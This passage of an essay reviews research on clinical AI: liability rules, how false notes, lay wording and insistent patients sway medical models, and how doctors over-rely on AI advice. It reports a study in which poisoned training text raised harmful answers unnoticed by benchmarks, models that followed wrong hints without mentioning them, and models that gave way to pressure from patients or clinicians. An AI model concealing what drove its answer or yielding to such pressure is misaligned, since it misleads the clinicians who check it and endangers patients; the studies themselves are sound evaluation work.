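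Leaving the final judgement to doctors protects their independence, but it can also protect a developer whose product was wrong. Developers have so far been able to argue that the doctor was responsible. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

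The AMA wants to change this. Its framework of October 2026 divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and takes aim at vendors' indemnification clauses, as reported by Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such clauses can make a customer pay for legal claims over the vendor's product. In November the association went further and called for laws with roughly this division:

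| Party | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|
| Physicians | Protection from liability if they used the product as intended |
| Developers | Liability insurance, and disclosure of the product's limits and performance data |
| Hospitals, insurers and vendors | Responsibility for harm when they required staff to use a particular product |

Hospitals would prefer that developers monitor the products. Provider groups have told the FDA that developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring duties that ignore how risky a product is.

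The AMA insisted on physicians' judgement in September and asked for a liability shield in November. The two demands are compatible if physicians are responsible only for what they control. A physician controls whether she examines the patient and reads the cited passage, but not whether a hospital makes a tool compulsory or an update makes the tool worse.

The phrase "as intended" is harder to defend. Software that is exempt under the Cures Act is supposed to leave room for independent review, so a doctor who accepts its advice without reviewing it has arguably not used it as intended. If the legal protection covered her anyway, she would have one less reason to review the advice. If it did not, courts would have to decide how much checking is enough, and doctors would be little more certain of their legal position than they are today.

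### When review is a formality

Critics of this approach fear that a hospital can name the doctor as the final decision-maker without giving her what she needs to make the decisions. If a tool makes 40 recommendations during her day and each takes three minutes to check properly, the checks take two hours. If she skips them, the hospital gets two more hours of patient care, and she still signs every decision. When something goes wrong, the record will show that a qualified person approved the decision.

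Better models make fewer errors, but the clinician is then more likely to miss the ones that remain. If she reviews about 200 recommendations a week and one in 200 is wrong, she will meet about one error a week, and few people stay alert when nearly everything they check is correct.

Even a careful physician would miss some errors. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may be unable to check the inputs. A system that sorts patients by urgency can also misjudge a case before the doctor knows the patient exists. Physicians should not have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when so much is outside their control, the AMA argues in a document that Vaidya (2026) describes in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

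Defenders of the clinician's role argue that only a clinician sees the whole patient. The American College of Physicians took this position in an August 2026 ethics paper. According to ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice*, the College holds that good care takes more than technically correct answers, because a physician must also consider the patient's circumstances, values and preferences.

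The doctor treating the man with atrial fibrillation may notice bruises on his arms, or learn that he takes ibuprofen from the supermarket for his knees, which raises the risk of bleeding with apixaban. He may tell her that his brother died of a stroke and that he fears having one himself more than anything else. These details could matter a great deal, and a model that read all thousand pages of his record would miss any that weren't written there.

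But the doctor with six minutes does not see the whole patient either, and may not know about the stomach ulcer on page 640. Her knowledge of the bruises is a good reason to involve her, but it doesn't by itself justify giving her the last word, because she could add what she has learned to the model's input and ask again. She has the strongest case for overruling the advice when she can name a fact the model lacked or a preference the patient has expressed. If she only feels that 2.5 mg is too little for a grown man, she should check the dose against the dosing rule.

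## Whether public and lay language distorts clinical answers

Knowing what tends to mislead a model would help a doctor decide whether to overrule it. Many people suspect that the public's false beliefs about health could pass from forums and social media into the advice that models give clinicians.

A popular misconception can distort a model's answer in three ways. A model might wrongly recommend an antibiotic for a woman with green phlegm and a six-day cough because its training text contained thousands of posts claiming that green phlegm calls for antibiotics. It might have learned the right answer but follow the same false claim in a document that someone supplied with the question. Or the question itself might sway it, for instance if the woman writes that she knows the infection is bacterial.

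A hospital can't change how a model it buys was trained, but it can choose which documents to give the model and how staff word their questions. Most experiments change only the documents or the question, because that costs less than training a model, and readers can easily mistake the results for evidence about training.

### False and biased text in training

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues added false medical material written by AI to the Pile, a large public collection of training text. NYU Langone, where the team works, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the text significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports the result as a 4.8% increase in harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them. Carew, a physician who summarised the research for colleagues, gives p =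 0.038. If the false text had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 26, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

The corrupted models did about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a buyer would not have detected the corruption from those scores. The team also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It flagged 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about four in five of its flags were correct.

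This is evidence about training text, but the team wrote its falsehoods to mislead and aimed them at chosen medical topics. In an ordinary forum, one person might recommend garlic for an ear infection and three others reply that it's a bad idea, so a model trained on the thread also learns the objections. Planted falsehoods can also look like research. NYU Langone's example is a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. A developer who kept only text that looked like research might include that study and exclude the forum.

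Bias can also enter training text without anyone deliberately putting it there. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote patient cases for 18 conditions, with ten versions of the request run 100 times each, for 36,000 cases in total. The researchers then compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures for each condition.

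| Compared with US figures | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients, median difference | +44 points | +31 points |
| Women, median difference | −27 points | −23 points |
| Conditions more than 20 points out for at least one race | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions more than 20 points out for gender | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

In earlier research that Docking and colleagues cite, GPT-4's median difference for Black patients was 15 points, smaller than the newer models' difference.

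The researchers changed nothing in the training, so they could only guess whether the models had absorbed stereotypes from the public. They point out that a model may instead be writing a typical patient rather than a representative one. If 60% of people with a disease are women, an author who invents the most typical patient 100 times will write 100 women, overstating the share of women by 40 percentage points without believing anything false. A small sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fits this explanation, because it described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group but never gave percentages.

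Models could have learned the habit just as well from professional text, since textbooks and exam questions are also full of typical patients. Docking and colleagues also measured how models write cases, but did not establish whether the same models give worse advice to atypical patients.

### False claims in the documents

Models in hospitals usually work from material that someone supplies, such as a patient's record. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested what happens when that material contains a falsehood, and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They ran 20 models on more than 3.4 million prompts. (The announcement from their own institution, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and over a million prompts. The larger figures appear in the journal's comment on the research, which University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language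 models and misinformation* reproduces.)

The false claims in *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* came in three kinds of text. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. Physicians also picked 140 health myths from more than 760 forum posts, and wrote and checked 300 short invented cases. The basic prompt asked the model to identify anything medically wrong or made up.

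Most of the figures below come from Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*.

| Material or model | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| All material, across the 20 models | about 32% |
| Altered discharge notes | 46.1% |
| Reddit myths | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, all material | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it, all material | over 60% |
| MediPhi, all material | 0%, because it refused almost every task |

In Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, who co-led the research, gave a slightly higher figure for the discharge notes, almost 47%. Reuters also reports that the highest rate for any model was 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) accepted more than 45% of the claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. The medically trained models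 did consistently worse than the general ones.

One of the false notes told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe it, and several models didn't flag this advice even though they were checking for mistakes. A doctor who asks for a summary of a discharge note doesn't normally warn that something in it may be invented, so models could miss false claims more often in ordinary use.

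Models accepted false claims about five times as often in professional notes as in Reddit posts. Adding that many people supported a claim made models almost 20 percentage points less likely to accept it, while adding that a senior clinician had confirmed it made them more likely to. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if models took popular opinion as their standard. The drop after citing popular support may be partly a side effect of the wording, though, since an obviously bad argument can make a model more likely to reject the claim.

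A bigger flaw in the comparison between notes and posts is that the claims were different. The Reddit myths included putting garlic in the rectum, and people have argued about such things online for years. The false recommendations in the notes were new, often mild, and buried among correct ones. A careful human reader would probably miss more of them too. Researchers would have to put the same claim into both kinds of text to find out how much the style matters.

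Omar and colleagues also did not measure the effect of training sources. Every model they tested had already been trained on some mixture of public and professional writing, and they changed only the text it was given afterwards. A model might even be good at spotting Reddit myths because its training text included Reddit, where the myths appeared together with rebuttals. If so, removing forums from the training text could make the model more likely to accept false claims. This is speculation, but the results fit it as well as they fit the opposite view.

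Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, came closer to isolating the effect of who makes a claim. They took 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions and added a sentence after the options. In one version, the sentence asserted that a particular wrong option was correct, without giving a reason. When the sentence cited an authority, GPT-5.4 chose that option 71 percentage points more often than it otherwise would. The increase was 53 points when the sentence named no source and only 4 when it attributed the claim to the patient. Each attribution was used with different questions, so the groups don't match exactly, but differences between the questions are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

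A bare assertion also misled the models more often than a fabricated clinical claim did. GPT-5.4 chose the endorsed wrong option 49% of the time after a bare assertion and 21% after a fabricated claim. Two other models showed the same pattern at higher rates.

Real records contain assertions like these. Linzmayer and Elhadad mention diagnostic errors that clinicians copy from one progress note to the next until the errors look like confirmed history. A model that reads such a record may repeat the error, and a doctor could then mistake its agreement for a second opinion. A doctor who wants an independent view would do better to give the model the findings first, without saying what she or her consultant suspects.

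### The same illness in a patient's words

The wording of a question can affect the answer even when every fact in it is true. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with 1,000 cases from MedQA, the medical exam benchmark. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, retold each case in three ways: in a clinician's wording, as a first-person account full of worries about money and work, and as a first-person account framed by family, tradition and bodily metaphor. A separate automatic check confirmed that each retelling kept all the original facts. Three physicians read 100 of the cases in all three versions and found nothing missing or altered.

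The researchers then tested 12 openly available models, with between 3 and 24 billion parameters, on the retellings. Average accuracy was 63.5% with clinical wording, 54.6% with the patient version that included money worries and 53.1% with the one that included family and metaphor. Every model did worse on both patient versions than on the clinical wording. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their drop in accuracy was no smaller.

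In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has behaved oddly for eight months. The right answer is Pick's disease, a form of dementia that tends to change behaviour and speech early on. The main alternative is Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations and stiff or slow movement, neither of which he has. Here are two versions of his story, with the answers from the 11 models that could follow all the instructions.

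| | Clinical wording | Patient's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | "paranoid ideation", accused a customer of witchcraft | "accused one guy of putting a hex on my store" |
| Speech | "progressive anomia and word-finding difficulties" | "Words just don't come to me" |
| Money | "financial mismanagement" | "I can't keep the numbers straight" |
| Hallucinations | denies them | "I ain't seeing things" |
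| Chose Pick's disease | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Chose Lewy body dementia | 3 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

In the version with family and metaphor, the patient says that he does not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there", and the models did exactly as badly. Singh and colleagues think the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version in the table doesn't mention phantoms. That version also ends with the complete original exam case, including the sentence that rules out hallucinations, and most models still got it wrong.

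Singh and colleagues checked several other explanations for the overall penalty. The patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, often left out the exact age and usually added some detail, such as a home remedy. Length and added detail made no measurable difference, and missing ages explained only a little of the penalty. But the program that wrote the patient versions used a setting that allows more random variation than the setting for the clinical versions, so the researchers don't claim that wording alone is responsible.

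These patients may also sound unnatural, since few shopkeepers would tell a doctor that the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket". The clinical versions closely resemble exam questions, which these models probably handle best, so part of the penalty may come from moving away from exam style rather than from lay language itself.

The team tried several remedies.

| Remedy (averages for 11 models) | Penalty for patient wording | Accuracy on patient wording |
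|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 points | 54.7% |
| Reasoning step by step, with an instruction to ignore the patient's style | 7.7 points | 58.7% |
| Rewriting the story as a clinical summary, then answering from that | 4.7 points | 58.6% |
| Extracting the facts into a fixed form, then answering from that | 4.9 points | 51.5% |

The accuracy gap between clinical and patient wording is a poor guide on its own. The fixed form halved the gap, but only because accuracy fell with both wordings, and fell further with clinical wording. The form lost about a quarter of the facts in the patients' stories.

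Rewriting helped patients without doing much harm to the clinical versions, and each model rewrote the stories for itself, so no better model was needed. But the models also made things up. About a third of the rewritten patient stories gave an age that the patient hadn't mentioned, typically eight years off. Measurements or doses that weren't in the original appeared in 29% of the rewritten money stories and 19% of the family ones. An invented age could lead to the wrong dose of a drug like apixaban, where the dose can depend on whether a patient is 79 or 80. A hospital that used this method would need to keep the patient's own words next to the summary.

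Doctors mostly do this rewriting themselves. A physician who hears about the hex and the muddled till will probably type something like "behavioural change, word-finding difficulty, no hallucinations". Lay wording is therefore riskier in tools that take the patient's account directly, such as an online form that patients complete before an appointment. Singh and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, which may cope better.

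### When the patient insists

Patients also come to their doctors with theories. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock et al., 2026) begins with the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. An AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. Two doctors whose study the AI had cited told him that the AI was wrong, but he accepted treatment too late and died of the cancer.

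The researchers tested how easily a patient's false belief can sway a model by staging conversations about 1,391 cases, with another language model playing the patient. The tested model read each case and ranked its five most likely diagnoses. The simulated patient then argued three times for a wrong diagnosis without adding a new symptom or test result. This diagnosis could be a close rival to the right one, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease the researchers had invented.

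Across nine models, the patient's belief became the leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, excluding those where the belief concerned an unrelated organ. The rate was 32.1% when the patient believed in a close rival diagnosis. Rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Adopted a close rival | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.7% | 2.8% |

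By contrast, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, adopted the invented disease half the time. The first two models were the free versions of the most widely used chat assistants when the paper came out in October 2026, so the average overstates the problem for most people who use a chatbot today.

How often models gave in also depended on how the patient argued. They gave in most often, in 43.0% of conversations, to patients who claimed to have a rare disease and complained that doctors had always dismissed them. They gave in less often to patients who cited online reading, feared the first diagnosis or quoted another AI, with averages between 12.6% and 21.9%.

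When a patient expressed only mild doubt and had no theory of their own, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations, more often than with most patients who argued for a particular disease. So the models were often reacting to being contradicted, regardless of what the patient believed. A doctor could trigger the same reaction by typing "are you sure?" after a correct answer. *When Helpfulness Backfires* likewise describes models that complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to identify the flaw.

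These changes reduced accuracy on the exam cases. Every model lost at least 11 percentage points when the patient argued for a close alternative, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12. On the harder cases, which came from published case reports, the models' first answers were so often wrong that changing them did not always make them worse. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made their answers easier to sway.

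This seems to contradict Linzmayer and Elhadad, who found that a patient's opinion barely changed GPT-5.4's answers. But in their study the opinion was one sentence in an exam question, while these patients objected three times in a conversation. The damage may come from repeated disagreement, although the two teams used different models and nobody has tested both set-ups on the same one.

Manoranjan and colleagues compared existing models, without testing new instructions or training of their own, and found that larger size and medical training both helped to some extent. With close rivals, Llama-3.3-70B changed its leading diagnosis in 65.2% of conversations, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 80.2%. MedGemma-27B, which shares a base model with Gemma-3-27B but has extra medical training, changed its diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 79.2% for Gemma. MedGemma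 still adopted the invented disease about a quarter of the time.

Comparing MedGemma with Gemma is the closest thing here to a test of how ordinary medical text affects a model. The result suggests the opposite of Omar's finding that medically trained models were easier to fool, but Omar's medical and general models differed in many respects, including size. Even the MedGemma comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical text, because MedGemma had more training as well as different training. Anything in the additional material, including examples of how to answer questions, could have made it firmer.

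### An experiment on training sources

To isolate the effect of training sources, researchers would have to start with identical copies of one model and give each the same amount of further training on different text. The obvious choice is guidelines for one copy and forum posts for another. But these differ both in what they claim and in how they put it, so a difference in the results would be hard to interpret. Four copies would solve this:

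- guideline claims in clinical wording
- the same guideline claims in everyday wording
- forum claims in everyday wording
- the same forum claims in clinical wording

All four collections should cover the same diseases in the same proportions. A language model could do the rewording, but clinicians would have to check that it had not added anything, because the rewrites in Singh's experiment often did. Every copy should then get identical fine-tuning and ratings, and the whole procedure should run several times, because chance affects training.

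Doctors who don't know which copy wrote which answer would then judge the advice by the expert standard. Suppose they found these shares of sound answers (the figures are invented):

| Training text | Clinical wording | Everyday wording |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline claims | 82% | 80% |
| Forum claims | 74% | 70% |

False claims would lower the score by (82 + 80)/2 − (74 + 70)/2 = 9 points, and lay wording would lower it by (82 + 74)/2 − (80 + 70)/2 = 3 points. Developers should then worry much more about removing false claims than about removing lay wording. If the two effects were reversed, an accurate plain-language leaflet from a hospital would be worse training material than a false claim in good medical prose.

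*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment outside medicine, in which researchers further trained four small models on Twitter posts. Some copies got short, very popular posts, and others got the same amount of text from long posts that nobody had liked or shared. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on school science questions fell from 72.1% to 57.2% as the share of popular posts rose from 0% to 100%. When the researchers sorted posts by quality instead, accuracy was 76.6% with no poor posts, 77.6% with 80% poor posts, and 67.7% with only poor posts. A fifth of better text was apparently enough to prevent the drop. Commercial models also train on mixtures, so the medical experiment should include several mixtures, not just the extremes.

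The medical text for such a test exists. *InfiMed2* (2026) describes a training collection with 29.78 billion tokens from medical e-books, 9.63 billion from scientific articles, 11.27 billion from medical web pages (about 20% of the total) and 5 billion of general material. Its developers combined these sources to make a better model, but another team could vary the web share while keeping the total fixed.

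Researchers could test models on real patients' wording by using *MedRedFlag* (2026), a set of more than 1,100 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. A verified clinician had responded to each one by redirecting the patient instead of simply answering the question. But the posts date from 2013 to 2022, and many models were probably trained on them, so researchers would also need some new questions.

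They should also repeat the experiment with the same training text but different raters, with physicians rating the answers of one copy of the model and members of the public rating those of another. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the ratings may contribute more than forum posts in the training text to a model's tendency to give way when a patient insists.

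## Whether clinicians can check a model's reasons and catch its errors

A doctor who suspects that a false note or an insistent patient has swayed a model can ask it to explain its answer. The explanation will usually be fluent and medically sensible, but it will help her find the problem only if it accurately describes how the model reached the answer. Even a correct answer can come with reasons that played no part in producing it.

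### Testing the stated reasons

Outsiders can't inspect the inner workings of a commercial model, but they can change a question and see whether the answer and explanation change with it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (March 2026), running three tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same 100 MedQA exam questions.

In the removal test, each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. If a step mattered, removing its evidence should often change the answer, but only about 10% of removals did.

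This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. One exam question describes a baby boy with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and white blood cells full of trapped microbes, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. If someone deleted the silver hair from the question, a good doctor would still reach that diagnosis from the other clues, even though the hair had been part of her reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time can miss steps that matter in combination.

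They also report that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, and suggest that the models had made up many of their reasons after reaching an answer. But the rate of harm is a share of the right answers, and the rate of help is a share of the wrong ones, which were far fewer. ChatGPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. The published figures imply that removing a step spoiled about 5% of its right answers and corrected about a third of its wrong ones. It therefore lost about five right answers and gained about three, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 92% to 90%.

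In the position test, the models first saw three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B. The aim was to see whether they would then pick B because of the pattern and invent a medical justification for it. When B was wrong, they chose it only 1% or 2% of the time, although earlier research had found that such patterns did mislead some models.

The hint test added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

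| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint in its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Here the researchers knew what had changed the answer, and two models left it out of their explanations. A student might also trust a hint that seemed to come from the examiner, but a faithful explanation would have mentioned it. The researchers searched for such mentions with a program, which may have missed subtle ones. Claude was more open about the hints but followed wrong ones about as often as the other models.

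### What physicians and lay people noticed

Afolabi and colleagues also had each model answer 30 questions that people had posted on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, with ChatGPT scoring highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay raters scored all three models favourably, with little difference between them.

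The two groups answered different questions, so their ratings aren't directly comparable. The lay raters judged how easy an answer was to understand, whether they could act on it and whether they trusted it. Still, their trust didn't match the differences in quality that the physicians saw. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were often harder for lay people to understand. This somewhat supports the worry that training on lay ratings can make answers worse. The sample was small, and most of the lay raters were young Europeans.

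Physicians can judge whether a model's written argument is sound, but they can't tell from reading it whether the model used that argument to reach its answer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) acknowledge this limit in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. Their scoring guide, which nobody has validated yet, assesses only the written reasoning. They cite research in which models often wrongly predicted how a change to the prompt would affect their own answers.

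A doctor can judge whether a model's stated reasons support its answer, but she can't rely on them to show how the model reached it. For example, she can check a recommended dose of apixaban against the dosing rule without knowing how the model chose it. But if the model agreed with her diagnosis because she had mentioned it, the explanation may leave this out and give only medical reasons, all of which might be true.

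### Looking for medical concepts inside a model

Researchers with full access to a model don't have to rely on its own account. As a model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers. These are hard to interpret because one number may play a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second program that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. It does this by minimising

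‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Ω(z)

where h is the original list, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and z records how strongly each feature is active. The second term discourages the program from using many features at once, which makes it more likely that each will stand for one recognisable thing.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, applied this to ClinicalBERT, a small model trained on hospital notes. They used it to predict which intensive care patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. To name a feature, they collected the ten passages that activated it most and had a language model describe what these had in common. Features for palliative care and for flare-ups of chronic lung disease raised the predicted risk of death, while features for walking independently lowered it.

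All of that makes medical sense, but other features responded only to things like the formatting of the notes. When the researchers blocked such features during training, the predictions improved. Blocking the same number of features related to death made the predictions worse. This is better evidence than an explanation written by the model, because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw the effect.

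The same inspection can show that a model has learned very little medicine. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, examined which words a model used to predict whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. The model relied heavily on "discharge", "dc" and "tomorrow", so it was partly repeating a plan the surgical team had already written down.

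These methods can't yet show a doctor why a chatbot recommended a treatment. ClinicalBERT is very small by current standards, and it produced a single probability, not written advice. All its notes came from one institution. Clinicians didn't check the labels, so a feature labelled "palliative care" might respond to those words in a note rather than to how ill the patient is.

### When the doctor reads the evidence

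A doctor who can't see how a model reached its answer can still read the evidence it cites. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (August 2026) tested how well this works in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built a retrieval system called CORA that answers questions about skin disease and shows the passages it used, which for this test came from European guidelines and a standard textbook. The answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could run on its own computers and keep at a fixed version.

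Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. This produced 736 decisions.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 |
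| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 |

When 46 physicians took a second look at their answers with CORA, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right one they overturned. Of the 46, 37 improved and one got worse. No group took a second look without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. The researchers also used only questions for which the system rated its evidence as sufficient, less than half of the original collection.

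Appropriate reliance requires two separate abilities, accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, which average accuracy combines. A physician can show the first only when she starts out wrong and CORA is right, which happened 171 times, and the second only when she starts out right and CORA is wrong, which happened 48 times.

accepted right advice = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

resisted wrong advice = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

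These physicians did not defer blindly, since someone who always followed CORA would score 100% when it was right and 0% when it was wrong. But they lost about a third of the possible benefit, and they abandoned their own correct answers about a third of the time when CORA contradicted them.

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so it was 87.5% accurate on its own, which is better than the physicians were with its help. Their final answers were right in 31 of those 92 cases but wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, mostly because they stuck to a mistaken first answer. Review therefore added more than twice as many errors as it removed. In the formula for a doctor's review given earlier, *c* was 34% and *o* was 10%. Exam questions favour the model in this comparison because they include all the relevant facts, whereas a real patient may have bruises that nobody has recorded.

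### How a citation can mislead

The physicians treated the same advice very differently depending on whether they thought a citation supported it.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was right, apparent support for its answer was associated with much better decisions. When it was wrong, physicians who saw no support for its answer nearly always kept their own correct answer, while those who saw support abandoned theirs in 15 of 23 cases.

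It was reasonable to take the citations seriously, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. Unfortunately, that also makes it harder to catch wrong answers that appear to be supported. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can cover the right disease and drug but omit the fact that decides the answer, such as when it gives the usual dose of apixaban but not the exceptions.

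However, the researchers only recorded how physicians judged the citations and did not assign support at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind. The sample was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure is wide, from 17% to 53%. To test whether apparent support causes the deference, researchers would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove them, merely share their topic, or contradict them.

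Checking was also easier in the study than it would be in a clinic. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, and participants had to judge every passage before moving on. A hospital that only required its doctors to open the sources would require less checking than the study did, so it shouldn't expect better results.

### Planted errors

A trial can establish cause more firmly by randomly assigning who receives wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put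 errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given advice containing errors. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. The effect on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest, because both groups received the same recommendations for the other three. It might have been larger still if everyone had looked at the advice, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

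The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. The advice also had errors in half the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and rarer errors might be harder to catch.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an older mammography study, suggests that even very experienced clinicians often miss an AI system's errors. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the suggestions came from the researchers rather than a language model, the study shows how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions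 but doesn't measure how well any product performs.

People are also poor at noticing when a system gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants used a diagnostic system whose reliability declined during the experiment. Afterwards, only six reported noticing. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable. Average trust and confidence fell slightly, so some participants may have sensed a problem they couldn't identify. A hospital that relies on its doctors to report problems could miss a bad update for a long time.

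### When the doctor sways the model

Errors can also pass from the doctor to the model. A doctor who types in her own theory may get it back as what looks like an independent opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 21 versions that differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering.

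Each model analysed every case in three ways: with the case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and with a flawed version of that list. To create the flawed version, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

The models still mimicked the clinician. Their lists shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs when they hadn't seen the expert's list, and in 93.5% when they had. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Expert input made models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the right diagnosis. But that diagnosis was on the list they had just read, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning rather than copying.

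Flawed input made the models 5.4 points less likely on average to include it. The effect ranged from a loss of 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o to no measurable loss for Gemini 3 Pro. The models also repeated harmful suggestions. Clinicians had rated how badly each flawed next step could hurt the patient. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones at least once, GPT-5 with the most reasoning repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11% at its higher reasoning setting.

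Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician disagree with the models' diagnoses, arguing for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen the right one. GPT-4o deferred to the clinician 100% of the time when the clinician was right and 97% of the time when the clinician was wrong. For GPT-5 with reasoning switched on, the rates were about 27% and 6.5%.

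These rates determine how much a model's agreement is worth. Suppose that a doctor and a model disagree, that one of them is right, and that each is equally likely to be. She argues her case and the model gives way. The chance that she was right is then:

GPT-4o: 100 / (100 + 97) ≈ 51%

GPT-5 with reasoning: 27 / (27 + 6.5) ≈ 81%

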